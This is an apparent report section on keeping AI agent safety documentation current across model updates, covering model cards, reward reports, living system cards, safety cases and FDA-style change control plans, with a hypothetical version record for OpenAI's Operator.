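The simplest proposal is to put a date and version number on the document. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues suggested a one- or two-page record for every released model. It gives the model's date and version and explains how that version differs from earlier ones. Readers could then check whether they had the latest model and match known bugs to the right version.

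In May 2025, these fields would have identified Operator's o3-based model and described how it differed from the GPT-4o-based one. But a model card has no obvious place for a separate monitor or a list of blocked websites, which are parts of the product.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) argues that issuing a new model card after each update isn't enough. One reason, which applies directly to agent products, is that the interface can stay the same while the trained model behind it changes. Another is that model cards don't record why the designers made their choices or what evidence would make them reconsider.

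One proposal is the Reward Report, a single document that a system's designers keep revising. Its last section contains a schedule for reviewing the report, a list of events that require an earlier review, and a change log. These events could include a safety metric falling outside a set limit or an audit demand from a group entitled to make one. Each log entry gives the date of an update, the reason for it and what the designers have learned from running the system.

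If OpenAI had kept a report like this for Operator, the May entry could have described how the first version behaved during four months of real use, which a card published at launch can't do.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote an example report with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. They also wrote reports for a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic control project. The format evidently suits different kinds of system, but these reports were demonstrations, so they are weak evidence that a company would maintain one through years of updates.

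### Living system cards

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), written by five employees of the software company Red Hat, contains the most detailed proposal for whole products. It describes a "Hazard-Aware System Card" that the developer updates with each version of the system.

| Part of the card | Contents | What a model swap could change |
|---|---|---|
| System blueprint | Architecture, intended uses, models with version numbers | The model's name and version |
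| Hazard analysis | Known hazards, the probability of each, safeguards against them | The probabilities, and any new hazards |
| Incidents and fixes | Security and safety problems fixed in this version | Whether earlier fixes still work |

Each hazard gets a number, such as ASH-2025-0023 (ASH stands for "AI Safety Hazard"). The idea comes from software security, where public CVE numbers let everyone refer to the same vulnerability. When products merge or change names, a reader could use the hazard number to follow one problem, such as an agent leaking data from a user's email, through Operator, ChatGPT agent and then ChatGPT Work.

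No central body assigns hazard numbers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would let each company number its own hazards for now, although they acknowledge that this could lead to duplicates and confusion. A fix to an AI model often makes a failure rarer without eliminating it, so an entry that lists a hazard as fixed needs to include the failure rate and the test used to measure it.

The proposal includes a fictional example of a health chatbot whose users discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The developer gives the hazard a number, makes a separate safety-check model more sensitive to such questions and adds a line to the chatbot's instructions. It then publishes version 1.3 of the card, with an entry that gives the date, the hazard, a summary of the fix and the parts of the system it affected. The chatbot's underlying model hasn't changed,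 so a new model card wouldn't have been due.

But the entry contains no test results, so a reader can't tell how often the trick worked before and after the fix, or whether the chatbot now refuses more harmless questions. The entry for version 1.2 also gives too little support for its claim that adjusting the model to respond faster affected no safety components. Such a claim should come with the test that supports it, because a change meant to save time can introduce a bug, as one to Claude Code did in March 2026.

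Sidhpurwala and colleagues want developers to generate most of the card automatically. When a company releases a version, its software would collect the model's name, test results, safeguard settings and open hazards from internal databases. It would check for missing required fields, sign the file and produce a readable web page. The company could also block a release automatically if a hazard had no listed mitigation, or if a safeguard had reverted to an older version.

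Red Hat's team published working code for a small version of this process. The code generates a web page from a data file and a template. This shows that the process is technically feasible, but not how well it would work for a large commercial agent whose model, tools and safeguards belong to different teams.

### Component lists and safety cases

Software companies often keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, so they can quickly check whether they use a faulty one. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose linking each system card to a similar list for AI that includes the models and their versions. They also propose documenting parts that most system cards omit, such as data connections, caches and access controls. Access controls can matter more than the model in an assistant that searches a company's files.

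After a model swap, comparing the old and new lists would show that the model identifier had changed and whether the developer had also changed the monitor or the tools. A business platform that lets customers choose their own model could generate a separate list for each customer.

In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) propose separate document templates for datasets, models and applications. Each application's document would refer to those of the models it uses, so ten products could share one model document. Developers would update a document by adding a new version and leaving the old one intact. The researchers tried the application template on a system that monitors safety at construction sites with live video and sensors.

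These links only work if everyone uses the same names for models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports that different sources listed one model as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Its tool, which covers 5,816 models, matches such variants to a stable identifier, but an undated name such as "gpt-4" could refer to any of several snapshots. The tool also has an optional field where developers can mark a model as superseded.

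A safety case addresses whether a product is still safe after a change, while a component list shows only what changed. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Industries such as nuclear power and rail have long used safety cases. The developer has to revise the argument when the evidence behind it changes.

In January 2025, a safety case for Operator might have claimed that its biological risk was low, partly because the agent misread DNA sequences on screen. Once OpenAI replaced the model, that evidence would no longer have supported the claim, and OpenAI would have needed to repeat the test or make a different argument. The claim that a separate monitor caught prompt injections would have kept most of its support, because the monitor hadn't changed.

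This would have made the missing biology result much harder to overlook, but it depends on the developer identifying the right connections at the start. If the original case had cited the low success rate without giving the reason for it, a reader might not have realised that a new model could invalidate it.

### Do documents follow updates?

There is little direct evidence on how often documentation is updated after a model changes. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) state in *AI Transparency Atlas* that major model updates rarely lead to updated documentation, but they don't measure how often. They attribute poor documentation partly to cost and partly to the division of work, since engineers, safety researchers and communications staff each hold some of the information. Their scoring system gives only 3.5 points out of 100 to a model's version, release date and version history.

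In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) found that about a third of the models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had no documentation file in December 2025 (753,881 of about 2.3 million). Many of the undocumented models are probably small experiments, and the figure doesn't show whether the other models' files are current.

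Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documentation they examined, most of it from 100 Hugging Face model cards. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different headings. This makes it hard for a program to compare two models' documents, or even two versions of the same document. Mamirov's team and the Red Hat team therefore want developers to publish the main fields in a standard machine-readable format.

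A more useful study would check whether, and how soon, a dated safety document followed each announced update to a set of products. GPT-4o would do badly, since none of the release notes for its six updates mentioned such a document.

### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a device manufacturer to get a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. To avoid repeating this for every software update, the manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without further approval.

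FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

1. A description of the changes, including how often the manufacturer expects to make them, whether they are automatic and whether every device will receive the same ones.
2. A protocol for making and testing each change, with pass marks set in advance and a procedure for informing users.
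3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests will control the risks.

The changes must be few and specific, and the device must keep its intended use. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain its model on new data from the same kind of patients, or to accept images from another make of scanner.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version. In OpenAI's results, ChatGPT agent resisted data theft better than the original Operator but worse than the o3 version it replaced, so a comparison with only the original would have missed the decline. A comparison with only the previous version can miss a long series of small declines.

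The manufacturer should state in the device's labelling that the device has a change plan. When the manufacturer makes a change that affects use, it should update the labelling to describe the change and the device's current performance. The public summary should cover the planned changes, test methods and required results, though the manufacturer can leave out trade secrets.

The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan can face legal action, including seizure of the device. The FDA issued a newer edition in August 2025 (FDA, 2025).

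Manufacturers have used these plans since about 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). But most of this experience comes from systems much narrower than a general-purpose agent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) counts more than 1,250 authorised AI devices, none of them generative.

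A product can be hard to follow over time. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) notes that successive approvals for the same developer often give different versions of the company's or product's name.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which doesn't propose any new rules. Covington reports that the FDA would hold the device's manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product, even if another company made the model. The FDA also asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to that company's model updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. Model developers could voluntarily file information with the FDA for manufacturers to cite. Businesses that build agents on someone else's model need similar arrangements.

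### What would carry over to agents?

The most useful practice to copy is setting a pass mark before the developer knows the test results. OpenAI could have required in advance that any new Operator model refuse high-stakes financial tasks at least as often as the previous one. ChatGPT agent refused fewer of these tasks than o3 Operator. If the same rule had applied to it, OpenAI would have had to improve the model, add another safeguard or explain publicly why it was lowering the standard.

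The FDA also expects manufacturers to keep test data separate from training data. OpenAI's prompt injection results for GPT-5.2 wouldn't have met that standard, because the test cases came from the model's training data.

The narrow list of permitted changes would be much harder to copy for agents. A diagnostic device has a defined purpose, but people use agents for shopping, coding, research and email, often in one session. A developer also can't fully predict what a more capable model will do. The developer could plan for a new model with the same tools and permissions, but adding a terminal or access to private accounts should require a new assessment. Under this rule, Operator's move to o3 might have fitted within such a plan, but its merger into ChatGPT agent would not have.

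Pass marks for prompt injection would also need regular revision as attacks improve. Without a regulator to approve the plan, a developer could set the marks low enough to pass easily, though publishing them in advance would at least let outsiders object.

The UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, has tried applying change plans to a product closer to these agents. At a workshop in February 2026, participants discussed three devices, including a tool that uses a language model to summarise patients' records. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that participants didn't think technical details alone could determine whether a change was significant. A small change to the interface could affect how a clinician reads a result, and reducing human oversight was likely to be significant.

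The participants also agreed that minor updates could add up to a major change, but they didn't settle when this should trigger a new assessment. They thought a plan shouldn't cover changes the manufacturer can't adequately monitor. For an agent built on another company's model, that could exclude unannounced updates to that model.

### An example record for Operator

The table below combines these ideas in a record that OpenAI could have published when it moved Operator to o3. The product version number is hypothetical. The other entries use information OpenAI had published by then, and blanks mark what was missing.

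| Field | Entry for May 23, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Product version | Operator 2.0, in ChatGPT |
| Underlying model | o3 Operator, replacing the GPT-4o-based model |
| Model snapshot | Blank |
| Difference in the developer version | computer-use-preview stays on the GPT-4o-based model, snapshot of March 11, 2025 |
| Tests rerun, with scores | Harmful content, one jailbreak test, harmful tasks, over-refusal, confirmations, prompt injection |
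| Checked, without scores | Biology tests, data-leak scenarios |
| Results inherited from o3 | Ratings below "High" for biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement |
| No new result | Biorisk tooling, autonomous replication, errors in 100 everyday tasks |
| Reasons for no new result | Blank |
| Safeguards unchanged | Prompt injection monitor, last tested for the January card |
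| Safeguards to confirm | Blocked websites |
| Superseded document | Link to the card of January 23, 2025, which still applies to the developer version |

The record would fit on one page, and OpenAI had already done most of the work when it prepared its addendum. OpenAI would still have needed to fill in the missing entries, confirm the website blocks and link the January card to the new record.

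A machine-readable copy would let other software act on the record. For example, whenever an agent's model changed, a company could suspend its employees' access to the agent until its security team had checked the new scores.

### Cost

The strongest practical objection concerns the pace of releases. OpenAI released new or updated GPT-6 models on at least seven dates between September 3 and November 17, 2026. Writing a full system card each time could delay useful fixes or encourage superficial testing. Developers may also ignore a demanding format. Reuel and colleagues note that documentation that requires filling in new forms has historically had little uptake, and they designed their own cards to be useful even when incomplete.

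Automation removes much of the writing, as Sidhpurwala and colleagues argue, and a developer can rerun many standard tests automatically. But automation can't replace outside experts who spend weeks looking for new attacks. Automated grading also needs its own version record, because a new grading model can change a score even if the product hasn't changed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites methods for separating the effect of a new grading model from that of a product change, but cautions that the evidence comes mainly from preprints.

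A better answer is to match the amount of documentation to the change. One possible scale would be:

| Change | Minimum documentation |
|---|---|
| Adjustment to speed, cost or writing style | Dated log entry and automated safety tests |
| Model update under the same name, or a weaker safeguard | Version record with old and new scores |
| New underlying model | Version record, all main product tests and reasons for any omissions |
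| New tools, access to private data or a higher risk rating | New or fully revised system card |

OpenAI already does something similar when it chooses between an addendum and a full system card, so the work is manageable for a large developer. The harder problem is that developers decide which row applies and have a reason to choose one that requires less work. A fixed requirement would help, such as a full comparison with the original version every six months, however small the updates in between.

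### Gradual rollouts and experiments

Developers often release a change to a small share of users first, or test two versions at once. A single page describing "the current version" would then be wrong for some users. Gradual release also limits how many people are exposed to a fault, so documentation rules shouldn't discourage it.

The product could show each user a version number that links to the record for that version. Several records could be current at once, each with its own start and end dates. If the developer withdrew an update, affected users would see the earlier record again. Version numbers would also have helped users of GPT-5.6 Sol distinguish its chat and Codex versions, which had the same name.

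Publishing the details of an experiment in advance could influence how users behave and spoil the result. For a minor change in tone, the developer could show a neutral version number and publish the details afterwards. This delay would be much harder to justify for a test that removes the confirmation step before purchases, because users need to know about the change while the test is running.

### Help to attackers

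A detailed record could show attackers where a new version is weak. Sidhpurwala and colleagues respond that public code helped people find and repair flaws in open-source software faster. They would publish the system's design, test methods and general hazards, but give attack prompts and filter thresholds only to trusted parties. A developer could generate public and internal versions of the card from the same data.

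The comparison with software is limited because developers can often repair an ordinary bug completely, whereas OpenAI concedes that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Publishing a newly discovered weakness before any fix exists could therefore do harm, so a short delay would be reasonable.

The risk of helping attackers is a poor reason to withhold the basic record, though. The model's name, the date of a change and an overall success rate would help them very little. Attackers can also try their methods on the product directly, while most users have no comparable way to check its defences.

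### Too many notices

Users who get a message about every update will soon stop reading the messages, but a developer can record every change without notifying everyone about it. The FDA makes a similar distinction when it recommends telling device users about changes that affect how they use the device.

A notice is worthwhile when users should change the agent's permissions, their supervision of it or their expectations, such as when it starts asking for confirmation less often. A slightly faster response wouldn't need one and could go in the log for researchers and company administrators who want to follow every update.
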